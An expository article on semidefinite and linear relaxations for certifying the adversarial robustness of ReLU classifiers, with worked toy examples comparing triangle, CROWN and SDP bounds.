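# Semidefinite relaxations for certifying neural network robustness, and how one program can cover many classes

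## What does it mean to certify a classifier's prediction?

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters an image's pixels by amounts too small to see. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and they are a concern for neural networks used in cars or hospitals. Certification is the attempt to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input. A certificate is stronger evidence than a failed attack because it covers every perturbation within that distance, including those a better attack might find.

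Semidefinite relaxation is one way of producing certificates. It replaces the exact problem, which is intractable for most networks of useful size, with a convex optimisation problem over matrices, whose solution gives a guaranteed but pessimistic answer to the original. The main alternative starts from the same definitions but relaxes the network with straight lines. It needs far less computation, but its answers are usually more pessimistic.

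### Scores, balls and margins

A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the vector z from the previous layer and computes a = Wz + b, where the weight matrix W and bias vector b are fixed by training. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), to each entry of a. The entries of a are called pre-activations, and the entries of ReLU(a) are called activations. The last layer outputs a directly, with one entry per class, called the class score or logit. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

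The allowed perturbations form a ball around the original input x₀. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, each coordinate may change by up to ε independently of the others, so the ball is a box. In the ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) and *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) both define local robustness with the ℓ∞ ball. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats Euclidean distance as the natural model for changes to a network's internal representations, as opposed to pixels. The choice matters because a method that handles only boxes has to enclose the ℓ2 ball in a box, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, a factor of 28 for a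 handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels.

Let y be the correct class and j a wrong one. The margin at an input x is

m(x) = (score of y at x) − (score of j at x),

and the worst-case margin is the minimum of m(x) over the ball. If it is positive, no allowed perturbation lets class j overtake y. A proof does not need the exact minimum: any number provably below it will do, so long as that number is itself positive. The convention here is therefore to minimise correct minus wrong, and a positive lower bound certifies. Papers differ on this. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, maximise wrong minus correct, which makes a negative upper bound the good news. Boyer and colleagues also accept a bound of exactly zero, where the two scores could tie.

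A network small enough to check by hand makes the methods concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

- pre-activations a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂
- activations z₁ = ReLU(a₁) and z₂ = ReLU(a₂)
- correct score z₁ + 2.4, wrong score z₂

The allowed inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the original input (1, 0), so x₁ ranges over [0, 2] and x₂ over [−1, 1]. The margin is z₁ − z₂ + 2.4. Its true minimum over this box is 0.4, at (1, −1), so the prediction is safe. Only some of the methods below can prove this.

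### Why nobody computes the exact minimum

The kink in the ReLU makes the minimisation non-convex. Fixing each neuron as either active (output equal to input) or inactive (output zero) would make the network linear, and a linear program could then solve the minimisation. But a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons.

Katz and colleagues gave the best-known proof that the problem is NP-complete, by reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment satisfies a list of three-part clauses. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of that proof and repaired them. One gap was a small piece of network that was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 but let every value between 0 and 1 through. The repair uses ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which equals |x − ½| and, on the interval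 [0, 1], reaches ½ only at the two ends. A network can sum these terms over n variables and subtract one ReLU term per clause, which at 0/1 inputs is zero exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause. Its output reaches n/2 somewhere on the box [0, 1]ⁿ if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. The box is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½, and the network has one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness does not depend on depth or on unusual input regions.

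The other half of their proof shows that the difficulty lies in finding the state of each ReLU. A guess of these states serves as a witness, since a linear program can check the rest in polynomial time. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complementary problem, so *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes it as coNP-complete.

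Verification can also be slow in practice. Katz and colleagues built the solver Reluplex by extending the simplex method to ReLUs, and tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. At one input point, Reluplex proved robustness for radius 0.01 in 6 seconds, but took 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for radius 0.1.

A complete verifier, given enough time, returns a definite yes or no. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the bound is positive, the input is robust, but a negative bound is inconclusive. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out. Complete methods have improved a good deal since Reluplex. The survey *SoK* (2020) reports that some can verify networks of several thousand neurons,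 despite their exponential worst-case running time.

An incomplete verifier can fail to certify a robust input because its bound is too loose. The share of inputs it certifies is therefore only a minimum for the true share of robust inputs, and successful attacks give a maximum. In an example from Maleki and Adibi on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a linear and a semidefinite verifier run in sequence certified 36% of the inputs, and the maximum was 48%. The 12% between these figures may or may not be robust.

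### Bounds on single neurons

Nearly every incomplete method begins by finding a lower bound L and an upper bound U on each neuron's pre-activation over the whole ball. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic. For each weight, it uses the end of the incoming range that makes the sum smallest to get L, and the end that makes it largest to get U. In the example, a₁ = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 + 1 = 3, and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − (−1) = 3. Both activations then lie in [0, 3], so the margin is at least 0 − 3 + 2.4 = −0.6.

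That bound is correct but too loose to be useful. It pairs z₁ = 0 with z₂ = 3, but z₂ equals 3 only at the corner (2, −1), where z₁ equals 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs, and in a deep network the resulting error compounds from layer to layer.

A neuron is in one of three states, depending on the signs of L and U. If U is at most 0, the neuron is stable inactive and outputs zero for every allowed input. If L is at least 0, it is stable active and the ReLU leaves its input unchanged. If L is negative and U is positive, it is unstable. Both neurons in the example are unstable at radius 1. At radius 0.25, a₁ stays within [0.5, 1.5], so the first neuron is stable active. At radius 1 with a bias of −4, that neuron's range is [−5, −1], so it is stable inactive. Stable neurons are linear over the ball and need no approximation, so all the looseness comes from the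 unstable ones.

### The triangle relaxation

For an unstable neuron, the graph of the ReLU between L and U is a bent line, and the smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle. Three inequalities describe it, in the form that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, give:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L).

With L = −1 and U = 3, the third inequality is z ≤ ¾(a + 1). At a = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.75. The triangle's area is ½·|L|·U, so tighter pre-activation bounds shrink it, in addition to making some neurons stable.

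Certification becomes a linear program if we use the triangle constraints for every unstable neuron and the exact linear relation for every stable one. The program's minimum is at or below the true minimum, because every real behaviour of the network still satisfies the constraints. In the example, the program's minimum is 0.15, at x = (1, −1), where the true activation z₂ is 2 but the relaxation lets it rise to 2.25. This lower bound is positive, so the prediction is certified.

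### Linear bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every input, and perhaps for every neuron whose bounds need tightening, is slow on large networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a faster method that uses matrix multiplications instead. It bounds each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the sloping top edge of the triangle. The lower line is z = αa, where the slope α is between 0 and 1 so that the line never rises above the ReLU.

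The procedure runs backwards from the output.

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden activations. Here that is z₁ − z₂ + 2.4.
2. Replace each activation by one of its lines, with the sign of its coefficient as the guide. The coefficient of z₁ is positive, so a lower bound on the margin requires the lower line αa₁. The coefficient of z₂ is negative and calls for the upper line ¾(a₂ + 1).
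3. Replace the pre-activations by their formulas in terms of the previous layer. The example has only one hidden layer, so this step arrives at the inputs: the margin is at least (α − ¾)x₁ + (α + ¾)x₂ + 1.65. In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for each layer.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function c·x + d over the ball. No solver is necessary, since the minimum is c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖, where ‖c‖ is the sum of absolute values of c for the ℓ∞ ball and the Euclidean length of c for the ℓ2 ball.

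With α = 1, the function is 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 1.65. Its value at the centre is 1.9 and the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 2, so the lower bound is 1.9 − 2 = −0.1. With α = 0, the bound is −0.6, which is no better than interval arithmetic. Both bounds are negative, so neither certifies the prediction.

In deeper networks, the same backward pass can also compute L and U for each hidden neuron by treating that neuron as the output. Zhang and colleagues reported computing a certified bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

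### Tuning the slopes, then splitting

Every α in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, so we can choose the α that gives the best one. In the example, the bound rises with α to 0.15 at α = ¾, then falls. The slope α = ¾ certifies an input that neither α = 0 nor α = 1 certifies.

Xu and colleagues built their verifier on this idea, and later papers call the bounding method α-CROWN. It uses gradient ascent to maximise the lower bound over all the slopes at once, clipping each slope back into [0, 1]. The bound is valid at every step, so stopping early is safe. They report that the method takes one or two orders of magnitude less computation than solving a linear program.

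The best slope gives 0.15, exactly the value of the triangle program, because the slopes play the role of dual variables of that program. Xu and colleagues take this result from *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). So for fixed L and U, no choice of slopes gives a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. In a network with several hidden layers, though, α-CROWN sometimes does better than a linear program with L and U fixed beforehand, because the slopes in early layers also affect the L and U of later neurons, and tuning them shrinks the later triangles.

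Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap between 0.15 and the true 0.4 by splitting the problem into cases. It picks an unstable neuron, say the second, and treats a₂ < 0 and a₂ ≥ 0 separately. In the first case z₂ is zero and the margin is at least 2.4. In the second z₂ equals a₂ exactly, and bound propagation with the previously unsuccessful slope α = 1 gives 2x₂ + 2.4, whose minimum over the box is 0.4. The smaller of the two bounds holds for the whole ball, so one split recovers the exact answer. Real networks usually need more splits, so the procedure keeps dividing the cases whose bound is still negative until all bounds are positive or it finds a counterexample.

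Earlier work had overlooked that some combinations of cases are impossible. In the example, a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, which is never negative, so the two neurons cannot both have negative pre-activations. Bound propagation does not detect this and returns a bound for the empty region. Here the bound is 2.4, which is harmless, but in other networks it can be negative with no neuron left to split, and the search then ends without an answer. Xu and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound with these bounds alone is incomplete for this reason, and that checking the fully split cases with a linear program restores completeness.

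On a deep network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the combined verifier averaged 82 seconds per property and reached the one-hour limit on 1.6% of them. The strongest competitor based on linear programs averaged 1,846 seconds and timed out on 18.4%. Each property concerned one wrong class, chosen in advance.

Splitting still takes exponential time in the worst case, and Chiu and colleagues observe that it typically becomes less effective as the radius grows, because more neurons become unstable and each triangle gets larger. The alternative is to start with a tighter relaxation, which semidefinite programs can provide.

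### What a semidefinite program is

A linear program minimises a linear function of a vector under linear constraints. A semidefinite program does the same for the entries of a symmetric matrix X, with one further condition: X must be positive semidefinite. This means that vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently that X has no negative eigenvalue. In symbols, the program is

minimise Σ CᵢⱼXᵢⱼ subject to linear constraints on the entries of X, and X ⪰ 0,

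where C is a fixed matrix of costs and ⪰ 0 is shorthand for the new condition.

For any fixed v, the inequality vᵀXv ≥ 0 is linear in the entries of X, so the condition X ⪰ 0 is equivalent to infinitely many linear inequalities, one for each v. The feasible set is therefore convex, every local minimum is global, and under mild conditions standard solvers can approximate the minimum to any desired accuracy. If X is diagonal, the condition only requires its diagonal entries to be nonnegative, and the problem becomes a linear program.

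The smallest interesting case is the matrix X with rows (1, t) and (t, q). Choosing v = (−t, 1) gives vᵀXv = q − t², so X can be positive semidefinite only if q ≥ t², and this condition is also sufficient. The pairs (t, q) that satisfy it lie on or above the parabola q = t², a region that no finite list of linear inequalities can describe. An entry such as q can therefore stand in for t², which is useful because quadratic constraints can describe a ReLU exactly.

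### One margin for every wrong class

The toy network had two classes and therefore one margin. A classifier with K classes has K − 1 wrong ones, and its prediction is certified only when the lower bounds on all K − 1 margins are positive. MNIST requires nine bounds per image, and ImageNet-1k, a photograph collection with a thousand classes, requires 999. Linear bound propagation handles additional classes fairly well because each one adds a row to the matrices of the backward pass. A semidefinite verifier that handles one class at a time must solve another large program for each wrong class. Boyer and colleagues try to remove this repetition by treating all wrong classes in one program.

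## How does a quadratic model of the network become a semidefinite program?

The joint program of Boyer and colleagues builds on an older one that bounds the margin against a single wrong class, the target class. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced that program for ReLU networks of any depth in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. They described the network exactly with linear and quadratic constraints, then relaxed this description into a semidefinite program. The version below is theirs with the signs reversed, so that it minimises the margin.

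### An exact ReLU from three constraints

Let x be the value that enters a neuron and z the value that leaves it. Then z = max(x, 0) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z(z − x) = 0.

The product z(z − x) is zero only if z = 0 or z = x, and the inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x leave only the larger value. For x = −2, the candidates are 0 and −2, and z ≥ 0 rules out −2. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, writes the product constraint as z(z − x) ≤ 0, which is enough because the two inequalities already make both factors nonnegative.

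A range can also take quadratic form. The condition l ≤ x ≤ u is the same as (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, and multiplying out gives

x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

Writing the two linear inequalities in this quadratic form puts an upper limit on x², which the relaxation would otherwise lack.

### The quadratic model

For a whole network, let z⁽⁰⁾ be the perturbed input and z⁽ᵏ⁾ the activations of hidden layer k, with H hidden layers in all. The margin is c·z⁽ᴴ⁾ + d. Here c is the last layer's row of weights for the correct class minus its row for the target class, and d is the difference between the two biases. The quadratic model is then

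minimise c·z⁽ᴴ⁾ + d subject to

- z⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ 0 and z⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ W⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, for k = 1, …, H
- z⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊙ (z⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾) = 0, for k = 1, …, H
- z⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊙ z⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ (l⁽ᵏ⁾ + u⁽ᵏ⁾) ⊙ z⁽ᵏ⁾ − l⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊙ u⁽ᵏ⁾, for k = 0, …, H − 1

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and every constraint holds for each entry separately. At k = 0 the last line describes the allowed inputs. For the ℓ∞ ball, l⁽⁰⁾ is x₀ − ε and u⁽⁰⁾ is x₀ + ε in every coordinate. An ℓ2 ball needs only the single constraint Σ(z⁽⁰⁾ᵢ − x₀ᵢ)² ≤ ε², which is already quadratic, so there is no need to enclose the ball in a box. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that any input region will do if linear and quadratic constraints can describe it.

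The range constraints on the hidden layers matter only after the relaxation. Before it, they are redundant because every actual activation already lies within its proven range.

The minimum of this model is the true worst-case margin, so finding it is still as hard as the original problem. The product constraints are not convex. For a single neuron, (x, z) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both satisfy z(z − x) = 0, but their midpoint (0, 1) does not.

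### Lifting to a matrix

The next step is to replace products of variables with new variables. Let v = (1, z⁽⁰⁾, …, z⁽ᴴ⁾) be the vector containing a 1 followed by all the activations, including the inputs, and let P = vvᵀ. Each entry of P is the product of two entries of v. Since v begins with 1, the first column of P contains the activations, and the rest contains their squares and pairwise products.

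Write P[z] for the entry that stands for z, and P[xz] for the entry that stands for the product of x and z. For a neuron with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and bias b, the constraints become

- P[z] ≥ 0 and P[z] ≥ Σ wᵢP[xᵢ] + b
- P[z²] = Σ wᵢP[xᵢz] + bP[z]
- P[xᵢ²] ≤ (lᵢ + uᵢ)P[xᵢ] − lᵢuᵢ

and the objective becomes c·P[z⁽ᴴ⁾] + d. All of these are linear in the entries of P. The whole difficulty now sits in the requirement that P really is vvᵀ for some v. That requirement amounts to three conditions: the top-left entry is 1, P is positive semidefinite, and P has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

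The rank condition is the only nonconvex one, because the average of two different matrices of the form vvᵀ has rank two. Raghunathan and colleagues drop it and keep the other two, which leaves a semidefinite program. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) identify this step in *(DNN)²* as Shor's relaxation, a general method for problems with quadratic objectives and constraints.

The resulting bound is valid for the same reason as the triangle relaxation's. For any allowed input, the matrix vvᵀ built from the network's actual activations satisfies every constraint, and its objective value is the actual margin. Dropping the rank condition only adds matrices that match no input, so it can lower the minimum but not raise it.

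If the minimising P has rank one, the bound is exact and the first column of P contains a worst-case input. Zhang notes that when a rank-one solution ties with others of higher rank, interior-point methods, the standard solvers for these programs, converge to a solution of the highest rank. The bound is still exact, but the worst-case input cannot be read off the matrix.

The drawback of the semidefinite program is its size. For the deepest network that Raghunathan and colleagues tested, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, v has 1,135 entries and P has about 645,000 distinct entries.

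### The program for one input and one hidden neuron

A minimal example has one input x, one hidden neuron z = ReLU(x), a constant correct score of 1.1 and a wrong score of z. The original input is −2 and the perturbation radius is 3, so x ranges over [−5, 1]. The margin, 1.1 − z, has a true minimum of 0.1 at x = 1, so the prediction is safe.

With X standing for x², Y for xz and Z for z², the lifted matrix is

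```
      | 1  x  z |
P  =  | x  X  Y |
      | z  Y  Z |
```

and the complete program is

minimise 1.1 − z subject to z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, Z = Y, X ≤ −4x + 5, and P ⪰ 0.

Its minimum is −0.025, so it fails to certify a safe prediction. The minimising matrix is

```
| 1      0.25   1.125 |
| 0.25   4      2.25  |
| 1.125  2.25   2.25  |
```

No real input produces this matrix. At x = 0.25 the network would give z = 0.25, and X would be 0.0625 instead of 4.

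To see what went wrong, we can write the matrix as the average of two matrices of the form vvᵀ, one with x ≈ 2.23 and z ≈ 2.12, the other with x ≈ −1.73 and z ≈ 0.13. Neither pair satisfies z = ReLU(x), and 2.23 is outside the allowed input range. But z(z − x) is about −0.25 for the first pair and +0.25 for the second, so the errors cancel and the average satisfies Z = Y. The average satisfies the range constraint in the same way.

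*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) traces the gap between the relaxed and true minimum to this cancellation. The relaxation constrains only the sum of the pieces, while an exact answer needs each piece to satisfy the constraints. The paper describes each neuron by z and z − x, both of which are nonnegative for a real ReLU. If no piece could contain a negative entry, the products z(z − x) could add up to zero only if each were zero, so they could not cancel. The first piece in the example has z − x ≈ −0.12 and would be ruled out. Brown and colleagues prove that a program with this stricter condition, plus suitable linear constraints, gives the exact minimum. That program is intractable, as expected, since the original problem is NP-hard.

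### The circle behind the ReLU constraint

Raghunathan and colleagues also interpret the program geometrically, which leads to a formula for how loose the relaxation is for a single neuron. A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors. The one-neuron program has three vectors, **e**, **x** and **z**, one for each row of P. The top-left entry of P is 1, so **e** has length 1. If we picture **e** pointing straight up, the number x, which equals **e**·**x**, is the height of the vector **x**, and the number z is the height of **z**. The entries X and Z are the squared lengths of **x** and **z**, and Y is **x**·**z**.

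Each constraint now has a shape:

- The range constraint says ‖**x**‖² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. This confines **x** to a ball whose vertical diameter runs from height l to height u.
- The constraint Z = Y says **z**·(**z** − **x**) = 0, so **z** is perpendicular to **z** − **x**. An angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so **z** lies on the circle that has the segment from the origin to **x** as its diameter (a sphere, if there are more than two dimensions).
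- The inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x keep only the part of the circle that is at least as high as both ends of that diameter.

When the matrix has rank one, all three vectors lie on the vertical axis. The circle's diameter then lies along the axis, so the circle meets the axis only at heights 0 and x, which correspond to the neuron's inactive and active states. Without the rank condition, **x** can tilt away from the axis. At a fixed height, a vector that tilts further is longer, so its circle is larger and reaches higher.

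The upper limit on z follows directly. The centre of the circle is **x**/2, at height x/2, and its radius is ‖**x**‖/2, so the top of the circle is at height (x + ‖**x**‖)/2. The range constraint limits ‖**x**‖, and therefore

z ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

The program can reach this limit for every x between l and u. At x = l and x = u the square root equals |l| and |u|, so the limit equals the ReLU at both ends and exceeds it in between. In the example, the square root at x = 0.25 is √4 = 2, so the limit is 1.125, the value that made the certificate fail.

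The formula also holds for a neuron with several inputs if l and u are replaced by L and U, the bounds that interval arithmetic gives for the pre-activation. The vector that enters the neuron is the weighted sum of the input vectors plus b**e**. Each input vector lies in its own ball, so the sum lies in a ball too, and the vertical diameter of that ball is the interval [L, U]. For L = −1 and U = 3, as in the two-neuron example of the previous section, the formula allows an output of up to 0.87 at a pre-activation of zero. The triangle allows only 0.75, so any advantage over linear methods has to come from the way P constrains several neurons jointly.

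The formula also shows that the relaxation is loose even for a stable neuron. With a range of [0.5, 1.5], the program allows z to reach 1.06 at x = 1, instead of 1. With a range of [−5, −1], it allows 0.30 instead of zero at x = −3. Replacing z ≥ x with z = x for a stable active neuron, and z ≥ 0 with z = 0 for a stable inactive one, fixes this.

### Why hidden layers need ranges

Adding the range constraint on z fixes the failed certificate in the one-neuron example. Since x is at most 1, z lies in [0, 1], and the constraint for that interval lifts to Z ≤ z. The bad matrix has Z = 2.25 and z = 1.125, so it is no longer feasible. Positive semidefiniteness requires Z ≥ z², which together with Z ≤ z gives z ≤ 1. The program then returns exactly 0.1 and certifies the input.

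This constraint added nothing to the quadratic model, where z ≤ 1 followed from the other constraints anyway. In the relaxation it limits the length of **z** as well as its height, and lengths matter more with every layer. A chain of ReLUs makes the effect visible. Applying a ReLU twice changes nothing in the real network, because ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), and Zhang uses this doubled ReLU to explain why the relaxation is usually loose over several layers. On the interval [−5, 1], with a range constraint on the input only, the largest output that the relaxation allows is:

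| ReLUs in the chain | True maximum | Relaxed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.65 |

These numbers follow from the circles. In the first layer, **z** can be a long vector that leans far from the axis, with little height. Each further ReLU lets it turn towards the axis, and turning through an angle θ multiplies its length by cos θ. Several small turns shorten the vector much less than one large turn, so a deep chain converts nearly all of the hidden length into height. With the constraint Z ≤ z on every neuron of the chain, the relaxed maximum is 1 at any depth.

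Real networks also have weights, which can stretch the vectors further from layer to layer. Without hidden ranges the program still has a finite minimum, because the input ranges limit the lengths of the input vectors and the weights limit how much those lengths can grow at each layer. But these limits are too loose to be useful. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the range constraints on hidden layers, the program certified fewer than 10% of test inputs.

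The two versions of the program differ slightly. Raghunathan and colleagues constrain the ranges of the input and of every hidden layer except the last, whose activations feed no further ReLU. Boyer and colleagues also constrain the range of the last hidden layer. In the one-neuron example, the only hidden layer is the last one, so the 2018 program returns −0.025, while the later version certifies the input.

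### Where the pre-activation bounds enter

For a hidden neuron, the pre-activation bounds L and U give the range of the activation, from l = max(0, L) to u = max(0, U). Both l and u are fixed coefficients in the range constraint.

Rearranging that constraint shows that P[z²] can exceed P[z]² by at most (z − l)(u − z), where z stands for P[z]. This excess is the squared length of the part of **z** perpendicular to the axis. The limit on it is largest in the middle of the range, where it equals (u − l)²/4, so halving the width of the range reduces this maximum to a quarter. Tighter bounds never lower the program's minimum, and they need no additional variables or constraints.

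Any method that produces proven bounds will work. Raghunathan and colleagues used interval arithmetic and found it sufficient for good certificates on their networks, though they noted that tighter bounds could improve the certificates. Boyer and colleagues take their bounds from α-β-CROWN, a verifier based on linear bound propagation. In practice, then, the semidefinite method starts from the linear method's output rather than replacing it, and loose bounds will weaken it too.

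Boyer and colleagues also use L and U in the range constraint, although l and u would be tighter. This is valid for an unstable neuron, since its activation lies between L and U, but it raises the limit on P[z²] from Uz to Uz + |L|(U − z). With L = −1, U = 3 and z = 1, the limit rises from 3 to 5. For a stable inactive neuron with U below zero, the constraint would be false because the activation is 0, which is above U. The model must exclude such neurons before the constraint is added, and Boyer and colleagues exclude them in their experiments.

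### Quadratic constraints without the lifted matrix

In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) derive a semidefinite program using ideas from control theory. They collect quadratic inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies and look for a weighted combination of them that proves the desired bound. The program's variables are the weights, called multipliers, rather than a matrix of activations.

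For the one-neuron example without a range on z, such a proof takes one line:

1.125 − z = ½(1 + x/2 − z)² + ⅛(x + 5)(1 − x) − ½z(z − x).

Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the two sides are equal for all x and z. The square is never negative, the second term is nonnegative when x is in [−5, 1], and the third is zero when z = ReLU(x). So z is at most 1.125 and the margin is at least −0.025, the same bound the lifted program gave. The multipliers are ⅛ on the range constraint and −½ on the product constraint. The second can be negative because the product constraint is an equality, whereas a multiplier on an inequality must be nonnegative.

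The multipliers for a larger network are too hard to guess, but a solver can find them. Subtracting the weighted constraints must leave a quadratic expression that is never negative, like the square above. A quadratic expression is never negative exactly when the matrix of its coefficients is positive semidefinite. Control theorists call this technique the S-procedure.

Brown and colleagues classify the work of Raghunathan and colleagues as the primal perspective and that of Fazlyab and colleagues as the dual one. In the dual, any multipliers that meet the semidefinite condition give a valid bound, even if other multipliers would give a better one. In the primal, only the minimum over all feasible matrices P is a valid bound, so a solver that stops early at a feasible P may report a value that is too high.

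The models differ in content as well. Fazlyab and colleagues use the three ReLU constraints from the 2018 program but add one for pairs of neurons. All neurons apply the same function, and the line through any two points on its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. For neurons i and j with pre-activations aᵢ and aⱼ, this gives

(zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ − (aᵢ − aⱼ)) ≤ 0,

even if the two neurons are in different layers. Once the product constraints hold, the inequality simplifies to

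zᵢ(zⱼ − aⱼ) + zⱼ(zᵢ − aᵢ) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds in a real network because every factor here is nonnegative. It may not hold for the lifted matrix, where entries that stand for such products can be negative, because the 2018 program has no constraint that forbids this.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues consider it infeasible to include them all even for medium-sized networks. Their experiments suggest that most pairs are redundant. Dropping the pairs within a layer did not loosen their bounds, while including pairs from different layers tightened the bounds a good deal in deep networks. With these constraints, their bounds on small random networks were somewhat tighter than those of the 2018 relaxation.

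They also use stable neurons. For a stable active neuron, the constraint z ≥ a becomes an equality, so its multiplier may take either sign. This corresponds to replacing z ≥ x with z = x in the lifted program.

The approach also extends to smooth activation functions such as tanh. A few quadratic constraints cannot describe these functions exactly, so Fazlyab and colleagues enclose the curve between pairs of straight lines. Two lines through the origin, with slopes α and β, give the constraint (z − αa)(z − βa) ≤ 0. For tanh, α can be 0 and β can be 1, and known pre-activation bounds allow a narrower pair. This model is loose even before relaxation, whereas the quadratic model of a ReLU network is exact until the rank condition is dropped.

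## How much tighter is the semidefinite bound than linear bounds?

For a single neuron, the semidefinite program is never tighter than the triangle relaxation and is usually looser. It can be tighter when several neurons share inputs, because the matrix P links their activations while the triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately. The size of the gain depends on the network and, above all, on the shape of the input region.

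### One neuron

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation x between L and U, the two relaxations differ only in their upper limit on the output z. The triangle's limit is a straight line, and the SDP's is the curve (x + √((L + U)x − LU))/2. They meet at x = L and x = U, and because the curve is concave, it is never below the line in between. With L = −1 and U = 3, the limit at x = 0 is 0.87 for the SDP and 0.75 for the triangle. The difference is largest at x = 0.5, where the limits are 1.25 and 1.125.

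The two limits are equal only when the range is symmetric about zero, because the square root is constant when L + U = 0. The one-neuron example that the SDP failed to certify without a range on z has the range [−5, 1], which is far from symmetric. On that range, z is at most 1 in the triangle, so a linear program certifies the input with the exact margin of 0.1.

The triangle's upper limit is linear in x and z, so we can add it to the SDP as a constraint on the entries of P. The combined program is at least as tight as the triangle program on every network. The 2018 program of Raghunathan and colleagues lacks this constraint, so it is not guaranteed to be tighter than a linear program in every case.

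### Two neurons that share inputs

Raghunathan and colleagues use a two-neuron example to show where the SDP bound is tighter than linear bounds. The problem is to maximise z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−ε, ε].

The true maximum of the sum is 2ε. If both neurons are active, the sum is 2x₁. If only one is active, it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if neither is, it is zero. None of these exceeds 2ε, and the input (ε, 0) reaches it.

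Each pre-activation ranges over [−2ε, 2ε], so the triangle relaxation gives z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2. Adding these gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε. The right side is largest at x₁ = ε, where it equals 3ε.

**SDP.** In the circle picture, a neuron with pre-activation vector **a** can reach an output of at most (a + ‖**a**‖)/2. Adding the limits for the two neurons gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + ½(‖**x**₁ + **x**₂‖ + ‖**x**₁ − **x**₂‖).

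The range constraints limit **x**₁ and **x**₂ to a length of at most ε. By the parallelogram law, ‖**x**₁ + **x**₂‖² + ‖**x**₁ − **x**₂‖² = 2‖**x**₁‖² + 2‖**x**₂‖², which is at most 4ε². Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4ε² have a sum of at most 2√2ε. The bound is therefore (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε. The program reaches it when **x**₁ points straight up and **x**₂ is horizontal, both with length ε.

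The SDP thus removes more than half of the triangle's error. The coupling comes from a single entry of P, because

‖**x**₁ ± **x**₂‖² = P[x₁²] + P[x₂²] ± 2P[x₁x₂].

Raising P[x₁x₂] lengthens one pre-activation vector and shortens the other. The triangle relaxation's value of 3ε corresponds to both vectors having the full length 2ε, which is impossible because **x**₁ and **x**₂ would have to point in the same direction and in opposite directions at once.

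The coupling also appears at a fixed input. At x₁ = x₂ = ε/2, the triangle relaxation allows any combination of z₁ from ε to 1.5ε and z₂ from 0 to ε. The SDP allows z₁ to reach 1.5ε only if z₂ is zero, and z₂ to reach its maximum of 0.87ε only if z₁ is ε.

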